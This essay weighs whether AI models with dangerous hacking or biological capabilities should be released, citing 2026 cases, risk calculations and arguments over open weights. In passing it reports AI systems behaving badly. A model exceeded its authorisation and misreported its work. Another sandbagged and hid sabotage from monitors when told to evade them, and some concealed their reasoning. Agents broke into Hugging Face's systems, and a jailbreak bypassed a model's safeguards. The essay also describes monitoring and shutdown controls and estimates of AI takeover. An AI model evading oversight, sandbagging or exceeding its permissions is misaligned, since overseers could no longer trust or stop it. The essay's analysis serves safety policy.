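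The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tried could write the same code. If so, the bypass added almost no risk.

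Even so, the government had some reason for concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so only the safeguards kept the public from using one of the strongest hacking models in the world, and someone had just found a gap in them. But the gap was narrow and led to routine defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that recalling every model with such a gap would essentially stop all releases of new advanced models.

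Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The government first allowed over 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. Their draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

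The only forced withdrawal among these cases had nothing to do with a capability threshold. The US government could stop a release without a licensing law, and Anthropic could comply within hours because the model ran on servers belonging to the company and its partners.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI had been treating new models as High in hacking since February. It rated the GPT-5.6 models High in both hacking and biology and, at the US government's request, first gave them to a small group of partners. With its next model, Astra, OpenAI faced the harder question of what to do at Critical.

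When OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and slowed the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that its training data had included some of the answers, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the browser software that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of a well-protected operating system.

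OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for such requests, but OpenAI planned to extend this access to security professionals through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development when capabilities are Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement, so the model was never officially Critical while its safeguards were officially inadequate. The company also concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently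 minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the framework's test for High capabilities. The Critical rating therefore led to stronger safeguards and a delay, but apparently not to a different standard for release.

The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Safety therefore depends heavily on the classifiers and on monitoring that can catch an attacker who keeps trying.

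OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. Astra never tried, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of tests. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes hide sabotage. This matters more for Astra than for a weaker model, because monitoring is one of the main safeguards against a model acting on its own.

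### GPT-6 Cyber

In November OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber, but not to the public. Unlike Astra, it specialises in hacking, and it outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. CNA reported that OpenAI gave it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the part of the programme for authorised attacks on clients' systems, and planned to extend it to all approved Red customers within weeks.

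Those customers face extra identity checks, and the riskiest tools work only from approved internet addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in about 0.07% of attempts, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The tasks were designed to provoke breaches, so ordinary work should produce fewer. But thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and a single breach by such a capable model could be serious.

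The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that OpenAI's limits on Blue, Daybreak's more widely available tier, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI had acknowledged in September that Astra's restrictions would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

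### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had reached no new capability level as far as is publicly known. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done.

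According to Jain, a model that gives up whenever it meets an obstacle is of little use, but one that keeps going may do things nobody allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models, but OpenAI was not satisfied that it would respect limits.

This decision depended on the model's tendencies, for which OpenAI's framework has no High or Critical level. The decision makes sense given what Astra could already do. A model that exceeds its instructions is mostly a nuisance if it can only draft emails, but it may break into another company if it is highly skilled at hacking. Vetting customers does little to reduce this risk, because the harm doesn't depend on a malicious user. By December AISI was publishing tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

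### Opus 5.5

Anthropic's releases in September were more routine. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but did not reach CB-2, again with some uncertainty, and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It appears to have reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September.

By then CB-1 no longer caused a noticeable delay, because Anthropic had already built the classifiers, access controls and monitoring it considered adequate for that level and could apply them to each new model. Once a company has prepared for a threshold, the threshold works more like a checklist than a barrier. This is efficient if the safeguards keep up with the models, but the company learns little when another model passes CB-1.

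On 6 October Anthropic replaced the original Glasswing arrangement, a special measure for about 50 organisations that had begun six months earlier. The standing programme that replaced it had three levels of access to Anthropic's hacking functions, and each level included Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Security teams could apply for the level that suited their work.

### How restricted access works

| Model | What the developer found | What it decided | Main stated reason |
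|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Exceptional hacking ability; not CB-2 | Vetted defenders only | Danger of misuse for hacking |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Treated as CB-1; close to CB-2 | Public version with filters, fuller version for vetted users | Safeguards now strong enough |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical in hacking | General release, with advanced hacking functions for testers | Safeguards sufficient |
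| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | Critical in hacking | Vetted customers only | Help for defenders without helping attackers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Weaknesses in respecting limits and reporting its work | No public release | Behaviour |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | Apparently CB-1, not CB-2 | General release | Existing safeguards |

In most of these cases the developer released the model with restrictions. Vetting reduces the number of people with access to a dangerous function and the share of them who would misuse it. Classifiers make it less likely that anyone else who tries to use the function will succeed. A developer can therefore release most of a model's functions to almost everyone, and widen access to the rest as safeguards improve or defenders repair more of their software. Anthropic began selling a model of the same class as Mythos Preview to the public nine weeks after withholding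 Mythos Preview, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning.

Limiting access to vetted users also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide who counts as a trustworthy defender, and large technology companies are much easier to vet than a volunteer who maintains an important program alone, though Anthropic offered such volunteers a way to apply. Each new customer adds an account that an attacker might steal. The approach also works only if the developer keeps the model on servers that it or its partners control. Z.ai couldn't reserve some functions of GLM-5.3 for vetted users once it had published the model's weights.

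The ratings poorly predict whether and how a model is released. Two models rated Critical were released quite differently because one was a general assistant and the other a specialised hacking tool, while a model with no new rating stayed off the market. Reaching a threshold affected who got which functions and how soon, but never barred release by itself. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to good safeguards or to commercial pressure, because there are so few cases and all come from two companies that earn money by selling access.

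Neither company found that any of these models could kill a large share of humanity. Hacking ability, even at the Critical level, is weak evidence that a model could cause mass death, and Anthropic judged that none of its models had reached CB-2. The strict rule, which bars systems that could cause a global catastrophe, would therefore not clearly have applied to any of them. Mythos 5 came closest. It is unknown how its developer would have handled a clear CB-2 result.

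## Should the capability alone be enough to bar release?

The strict rule would bar a developer from releasing its newest model if it found clear evidence that the model could kill a tenth of humanity, however good the model's filters were and however many diseases it might help to cure. No leading developer has adopted this rule, but some scientists, campaigners and former AI company staff argue for something close to it.

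### The argument for a bar

Supporters of a bar seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from several texts, it has four premises.

1. A global catastrophe would be irreversible, so nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.
2. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of such an event well enough to rely on the estimate.
3. Safeguards have failed before and may fail again.
4. A line fixed in advance resists commercial pressure better than a judgement made at launch.

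Someone who accepts all four will conclude that a developer should consider only the capability, because every other factor is too uncertain or too easy to distort.

The best-known appeal for fixed lines is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". One of their examples would ban deploying AI systems that make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop.

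That example could mean either the strict rule or the weaker one. If the "AI system" is the model alone, no filter can make its deployment lawful, but if it includes the filters and monitoring, a developer could comply by making them good enough. The organisers endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so signing commits nobody to either reading. The signatories include Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

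The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of very advanced AI, wants to stop such systems before the question of release arises. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt all work that advances general AI capabilities, possibly for decades, while people keep today's useful applications. The agreement would ban training new models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU's AI Act adds duties. The team applies the argument from irreversibility and unknown likelihood to development. It argues that AI development probably has a point after which people could no longer correct a system's faults, and that nobody knows where that point is.

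Governments are far from agreeing on any such line, though the campaign asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, backed the idea in September. The same month, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking for an international framework in late November. He spoke of comparable safety assessments and independent oversight, which fit the weaker rule at least as well as the strict one.

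### Harm that cannot be undone

Withholding a system can also do irreversible harm. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says that AI could speed up work such as vaccine research, the discovery of treatments and disease surveillance, but that the same abilities can remove obstacles for an attacker. If a model would have led to a new treatment, some patients will die because its developer withheld it, and releasing the model later won't help them.

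A defender of the bar can reply that a society that waits a year loses that year's benefits but can still release the system later, while one that releases it too early may lose hundreds of millions of people and much of its ability to recover. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value", and it is a good reason to wait when people are likely to learn something by waiting.

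But the strict rule removes much of this advantage, because it would still bar release even if engineers built far better safeguards or governments stockpiled vaccines during the wait. Option value therefore supports delaying release until protection is good enough, which is the weaker rule with a demanding condition.

A release can also be reversible even when the harm it might cause is not. Anthropic could undo the release of Fable 5 within hours, which would have been impossible if it had published the weights. Being able to withdraw a model helps a great deal if trouble would begin with small incidents, but it helps little if the first successful attack starts a pandemic, since switching off the model would not stop the disease.

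The treaties that the red-lines campaign cites as precedents mostly don't ban a capability as such. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to hold microbes and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep a deadly virus to make a vaccine. A rule based on purpose is harder to apply to software. An inspector can count vials and ask what they are for, but the same copy of a model can serve both a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist. Still, the precedents show that countries can agree to ban weapons, which is weak evidence that they would ban a useful tool because it could help to make one.

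### Leaving likelihood out

Koessler and colleagues consider thresholds that ignore likelihood too strict, because capability is only one part of risk. They also point out that any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has quantified it. Likewise, anyone who forbids a release because of what might happen is treating the chance of harm as high enough to outweigh the benefits, even without naming a figure.

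Supporters of a bar answer that the figures are worthless. Even Karnofsky, who favours a more flexible approach, expects that analysis of these threats will never be as rigorous as people would like and will always rely heavily on judgement calls about likelihood. Waiting for better evidence may not help. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, rejects smaller first steps partly because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

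Sceptics also distrust the figures, but for the opposite reason. Two long-standing critics of environmental doom forecasts argue in Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* that people should examine how a disaster could actually happen and what assumptions lie behind precise-looking estimates. They expect that new risks will usually resemble old ones, and that the remedies will be less sweeping than either side supposes. If nobody can trust an estimate of catastrophe, a high one is as doubtful as a low one, so the uncertainty alone doesn't show which way to err.

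MIRI's team cites a 10% chance of extinction, a figure it calls popular among researchers, and argues that accepting such a chance is out of line with how people manage other risks. Counting only people now alive, that chance amounts to 820 million expected deaths. The figure refers to AI development as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much danger one release adds. If it were even roughly right for a single release, a developer wouldn't need a more precise estimate to decide whether to go ahead.

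### The break-even probability

Instead of estimating the exact chance of catastrophe, a developer can calculate how high it would have to be for the expected harm to outweigh the benefits. Suppose catastrophic misuse would kill 820 million people and release would save one million lives. Release would then cause more expected deaths than it prevents if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 million divided by 820 million, or about 0.12%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers.

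| Deaths if the worst happens | Break-even if release saves 100,000 lives | If it saves 1 million | If it saves 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None: release wins even if the deaths are certain | None | None |
| 15 million | 0.67% | 6.7% | 67% |
| 820 million | 0.012% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 8.2 billion | 0.0012% | 0.012% | 0.12% |

Whether a system passes this test depends heavily on how many people it could kill. A system that could kill a tenth of humanity can fail because of a danger too small for most safety tests to detect, but one whose worst use would kill 10,000 people could pass even if somebody were sure to misuse it.

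It may still be impossible to tell whether a release's risk is above or below break-even. In a 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues, experts thought the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on one test. Suppose a single release caused this whole rise of 1.2 percentage points and saved a million lives a year. If one in ten of the added epidemics killed a tenth of humanity, the release would add a 0.12% chance of global catastrophe each year, which is the break-even point. If only one in a hundred did, the added chance would be 0.012%. (The smaller epidemics would also kill people, which weakens the case for release.) The decision could therefore depend on a fraction for which there is almost no evidence, and this is the best argument for relying on capability.

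The number of lives a release would save is just as uncertain. A developer should count only the lives that this release would save compared with the next best option. If giving the model to selected medical laboratories would save 900,000 of the million, opening it to everyone would save only 100,000 more, and the extra risk at which open release breaks even would fall to 0.012%.

A test applied to one release at a time can also let a large total risk build up. Suppose developers release ten models a year, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a global catastrophe and each saving a million lives. Every release passes the test, but over 20 years and 200 releases the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. The policy still saves more lives than it takes in expectation, with 200 million saved and an average of 164 million lost.

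Most people would probably refuse that trade-off. An 18% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is close to the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette, and the figure of a million lives per release is a generous guess. Each release would need a chance of catastrophe below about one in 20,000 to keep the total chance over 20 years below 1%. A regulator would therefore do better to limit the total risk from all releases and give each developer a share of that limit.

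The 18% figure is based on the assumption that each release adds a new and independent danger. Ten similar models released in one year may add little more danger than the first alone, which would make the total lower. If models keep improving, later releases may each carry a risk far above 0.1%, which would make the total higher.

### How good safeguards would have to be

Supporters of a bar can point to safeguards that have failed. Federal investigators got attack plans from four leading companies' models in 2026, and Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's protections within days of its launch. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly begun to doubt whether anyone can release their strongest internal models safely. According to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, which draws on unnamed sources quoted by Axios, some of these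 models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them. These anonymous reports are weak evidence about any one model, but they are consistent with what OpenAI published about Astra.

*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes an objection that applies to both the strict rule and many safeguards. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email looks like any other message, and the harm lies in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside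 the model, for example in email filters.

For mass death, this means that if a model fails to refuse a request, disaster need not follow. The user may still have to get past a DNA supplier that checks orders, and a health service may contain an outbreak. Even whether a model "could kill 820 million people" depends on those defences. With excellent air filtration and very fast vaccine production, the same model might not have that capability.

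Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. The comparison with phishing is weakest where the model supplies most of what an attacker lacks. Very few honest people need detailed help with making a pandemic virus, while millions have a use for an ordinary email, so a developer can remove or restrict the help with viruses and take much less away from legitimate users. Defences outside the model also take years to build, and a developer can't assume that they exist when it decides on a release. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong against any fixed statement of what a model can do, but it supports release only if somebody has put the outside defences in place.

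The main alternative to a bar is the if-then commitment, which Karnofsky explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The developer promises in advance that if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay release, or even development, until certain protections are in place. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must first ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it.

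Karnofsky also proposes that a protection is worth demanding only if the expected damage it prevents outweighs its drawbacks, including any delay to useful applications. He calls this a high bar. Safeguards would then grow with the danger, so a developer would spend little on safeguards for a model that could help with small frauds but might wait years before releasing one that could start a pandemic. Until an adequate safeguard exists, the commitment has the same effect as a strict bar on release.

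Whether safeguards would reduce the risk enough depends on how large it is without them. Suppose release without safeguards would save a million lives but carry a 5% chance of killing 820 million people. Safeguards would have to remove about 98% of the danger to bring that chance down to 0.12%, the break-even point where expected deaths equal lives saved. Experts in the 2025 survey expected its package of safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, which would leave a 0.5% chance, four times too high. If the chance without safeguards were 1%, the same package would lower it to 0.1%, just below break-even.

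The dispute over safeguards is therefore partly about facts that tests can establish. Newman and colleagues think that present safeguards are often too weak to rely on alone, and they want every developer's plans to allow for refusing a release. Their conclusion fits the evidence better than the strict rule does. Past failures are a good reason to demand several independent layers of protection, with outside proof that each works, but they can't show that no future safeguard will be enough.

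### Lines fixed in advance

By launch day, a company has spent heavily on a model and has staff who want it to succeed. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers. At the least, people without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision, as Saunders recommends in *Principles for the AGI Race*.

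A promise made before anyone knows how profitable a model will be may reduce this pressure. If-then commitments and numerical limits on risk are also set in advance, so this argument favours deciding early but doesn't specifically support a rule that ignores safeguards.

A bar has one practical advantage in that anyone can see whether a company has kept it. But a company under a strict bar would face the strongest temptation earlier, when it decides whether the model has the forbidden capability. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold between April and June 2026, when crossing it would have led only to stronger safeguards and a written case. A company that stood to lose the whole product would have more reason to find that its model fell just short of the threshold.

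Companies can also gradually cross a line without formally abandoning it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments somebody might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI systems showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since behaved this way in experiments, and the essay concludes that developers should now pause, as they would have promised to. The example also shows that a good line is hard to choose years ahead. Deception by a weak model in a laboratory is a useful warning, but it poses little danger by itself, and a pause in response might have come before anyone knew which safeguards to work on.

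Both kinds of rule would work better if someone other than the developer set the threshold and judged whether a model had crossed it. That would remove much of the commercial pressure on the decision, so the case for barring release on capability alone, whatever the safeguards, is strongest where the developer is the only judge.

### When the worst case should govern

If we count only expected deaths, the certain loss of a million people is about as bad as a 0.12% chance of losing 820 million. Philosophers have asked whether some decisions call for more caution than this. The simplest cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nobody can follow it all the time, because even everyday acts like crossing a road could end in death.

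In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that maximin is reasonable under particular conditions, which he takes from John Rawls.

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees them.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could veto anything by imagining a disaster.

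Releasing a system that could kill a tenth of humanity meets some of these conditions, since the outcome is plainly unacceptable and the probability estimates are poor. It is much less clear that people care little about the possible gains. A cancer patient has a great deal to gain from a better model, while a person who is healthy and well off may have less. This condition holds best where a safer option already provides most of the benefit. It is therefore a good reason to choose guarded access over open weights, but a weaker reason to choose no release over guarded access.

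Gardiner's demand for realism also reintroduces likelihood. To decide that a threat is realistic, somebody has to judge that its probability is not negligible, which takes some of the same evidence as estimating that probability. But this judgement is much easier than an estimate, because it doesn't require choosing between 0.01% and 1%.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions can be dangerous too. A principle that forbids every step that might do serious harm also forbids bans, since a ban can lead to deaths. In his 2007 paper *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, he defends a narrower version. Regulators should take special care over possible catastrophes even when they can't assign a probability, much as a household pays more for fire insurance than its average loss from fires. But they should still count a precaution's costs and the new risks it creates,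 and choose the least expensive one that works. If a government counted each death in a catastrophe five times, the break-even risk would fall from 0.12% to about 0.024%. Sunstein's approach thus justifies accepting less risk, while the strict rule would bar release because of the capability alone, however small the risk.

Withholding a system can also have a terrible worst case. A natural or engineered pandemic might kill a tenth of humanity when the withheld model could have helped design a vaccine in time. If both options can end in the same catastrophe, maximin gives no reason to prefer either, and the decision again depends on how likely the catastrophe is under each.

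A supporter of the bar can answer that the developer's own staff could use the model in such an emergency, but they would be a poor substitute for thousands of vaccine researchers around the world. The strict rule also forbids release to vetted outsiders, which makes the worst case of withholding the model worse than necessary. An exception for selected public laboratories would remove most of that problem, but it would turn the strict rule into a form of the weaker one.

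### Greenblatt's argument about open weights

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where such models exist only behind good safeguards. He still declines to campaign against these releases.

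Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very large event. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks the models would raise the annual chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, so the rest must come from the amount above 0.1% and from the possibility of worse pandemics. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to commit such an attack. One widely reported attack might also inspire others, as mass shootings do.

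He first weighs these deaths against ordinary benefits. At $1 million to $10 million per life, they amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than the same model would if it ran only on its developer's servers, and he doubts that they would. If nothing else mattered, he would consider the releases harmful.

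Greenblatt's answer changes because of the danger that AI systems will one day take control from people. He puts the chance of this at roughly 30% and expects AI takeover and other sources to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged over all outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model and study its internal workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these effects probably reduce the danger of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths from biological attacks.

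Greenblatt's conclusion depends heavily on the size of that later danger. Twenty percent of humanity is 1.64 billion people, so a year of releases that caused 100,000 deaths would prevent as many if it reduced the later deaths by one part in 16,400. Someone who thought the later danger a hundred times smaller would need a reduction of one part in 164, which releases are far less certain to achieve. If open weights slightly increased the danger of a takeover, there would be no benefit left in this calculation. Greenblatt acknowledges that they probably also help outsiders to advance AI capabilities in general, which he considers bad on balance, so even whether they raise or lower the danger is a matter of judgement.

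He would not campaign for these releases, because they would exact "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks the people most worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against them either, partly because open models are popular and the fight would demand a lot of them. He thinks they should press companies to keep their existing promises and be honest about the dangers. He also thinks that publishing such a model without the approval of an impartial and legitimate third party is an aggressive, one-sided act by a company.

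Readers have several grounds for disagreement.

**The estimate of deaths.** Vasco Grilo, commenting on the essay, calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics kill an average of 2.36 million people a year, adjusted to today's population. Greenblatt's figure would raise this by about 4%, and Grilo could not tell whether that increase was too high or too low. Righetti's later calculation implies that AI coaching without safeguards would add about 12,000 deaths a year. This is an eighth of Greenblatt's figure, but the calculation's range easily includes his figure.

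Greenblatt assumes that closed models have high-quality safeguards. If attackers can get the same help from closed models, as the federal investigators' results suggest they sometimes can, publishing weights adds fewer deaths. The benefits of publishing weights may also be smaller than he thinks. He concedes that they would shrink considerably if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models.

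Saunders thinks nobody should impose significant risks on other people without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Greenblatt acknowledges that the benefit is uncertain, so these releases would fail that test. Most of the people who might die in a pandemic also have no say in the decision. This is a serious objection, and the impartial third party that Greenblatt mentions would only partly answer it.

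**Precedent.** Some people favour an early bar so that companies will be used to withholding weights when the danger is greater. Greenblatt finds this unconvincing because it means a hard fight over releases that may do more good than harm. He guesses that companies and governments will not want to publish the weights of much more capable models anyway. Alibaba's decision in 2026 to withhold the weights of its newest Qwen model supports his guess only slightly, since it is one company's choice.

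Greenblatt thinks open weights would probably become harmful once models could make AI research about 1.5 times as fast or could copy themselves and survive without help. He is less confident about models that could greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but leans the same way. Anthropic described Mythos 5 in 2026 as close to its threshold for help with new weapons. An open-weight model with that ability would be near the point where Greenblatt expects the harm of open weights to outweigh the benefit, and the system considered here, which could kill a tenth of humanity, would be well past it.

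### Different answers for different cases

The strength of the case for barring release depends heavily on who would have the system, how the harm would happen and how many people could die.

| Case | If the worst use would kill thousands | If it would kill a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded access, malicious user | No. Safeguards, likelihood and benefits should all count | No, but the developer must prove that its safeguards reduce the danger to a very low level |
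| Open weights, malicious user | No, though the developer should test an altered version first | Yes |
| Guarded access, system that might act on its own | No. Its tendencies and the controls on it matter more | Yes for now, and for internal deployment too |
| Open weights, system that might act on its own | Usually no, but the evidence about its behaviour must survive retraining | Yes |

The strict rule comes closest to being justified for the open-weight release of a system that could kill a tenth of humanity. After release, the developer can't enforce safeguards, withdraw the model or know what others will add to it. Guarded access would usually provide most of the benefit, so Gardiner's conditions fit well. Filtering the training data is not an objection to the rule, because it changes the capability itself. If the filtering works even after determined retraining, the rule no longer applies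 to the system.

A complete bar based on capability alone would ignore how well a developer guards access to its model. Two companies might have equally dangerous models, but one has strong monitoring and a few hundred vetted laboratories as customers, while the other has weak filters and millions of anonymous users. A rule that treats them alike gives the careless company no reason to improve. The developer should still bear a heavy burden of proof, and should withhold the model if outside experts can't agree that the remaining danger is very small.

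Checking customers does little about a system that might act on its own. The release decision should in principle depend on such a system's tendencies, but present tests of tendencies are poor and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Homeland Security News Wire notes that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative. This is reassuring about current systems, but much less so about a future system with far greater abilities. Until developers can show that such a system is trustworthy or that they can control it, its capability is the best evidence available. Barring release alone would be the wrong remedy, since the system could still cause harm from the developer's own computers. On this point, MIRI's argument for stopping earlier is persuasive, even for people who reject a halt to all advanced AI.

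A system that belongs in more than one row should have to meet the stricter requirement. Harms between the two columns need an intermediate answer. For example, a system that could kill 50 million people would be far below the line for a global catastrophe. But if releasing it would save a million lives, a 2% chance of disaster would make the expected deaths equal the lives saved, and a developer that couldn't confidently rule out such a chance should not release it.

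## What does withholding a system achieve?

Withholding a system removes only part of the danger, because the developer still has it. The weights stay on the company's servers, staff can use the system, and it may be carrying out long tasks on its own. The protection also lasts only until somebody else releases something similar.

### Harm without release

A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without filters or monitoring, as with an open-weight model, and the developer could not recall it. Anthropic admitted in June 2026 that a determined and sophisticated state might get the unprotected version of Mythos 5. In one respect, having a withheld system stolen could be worse than releasing it openly, because the attacker would have the system while most defenders did not.

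Anthropic has since moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, partly to protect the weights better, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Dozens of technical staff have switched to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to join them. In The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

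Withholding a system from the public does not stop a company's own employees from misusing it. A would-be mass murderer among them is unlikely, because they are far fewer than members of the public and the company can vet them. But some employees work with versions of the model that have no filters, and some know how the monitoring works.

The system's own actions are the best-documented of these dangers. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures by another unreleased model, trained for long tasks. OpenAI's earlier tests had missed these failures, and staff saw them only after they began using the model in their work. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions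 before it let some staff use the model again.

In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That number is an allegation no court has tested, but the break-in alone shows that a system can harm outsiders before its developer has decided whether to release it.

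### A review at each stage

OpenAI's two new safety reviews take place before internal deployment and before release, the points where the danger changes. During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models off the live internet and inside several layers of isolation. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. In its November account, OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this point, so it relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. After release, it also has to deal with misuse by a very large number of people.

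Staff also need to be able to stop a model that misbehaves. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system, Control Room, that can halt any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The software that runs a model needs Control Room's approval before it produces each response. If Control Room fails, every request is blocked until it is working again. This design is sensible because an attacker or a rogue model can't escape control simply by disabling the system.

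The 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitoring model has decided to intervene. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have continued for about an hour. By November a monitoring model could order the stop itself, which should be much faster if it recognises the problem.

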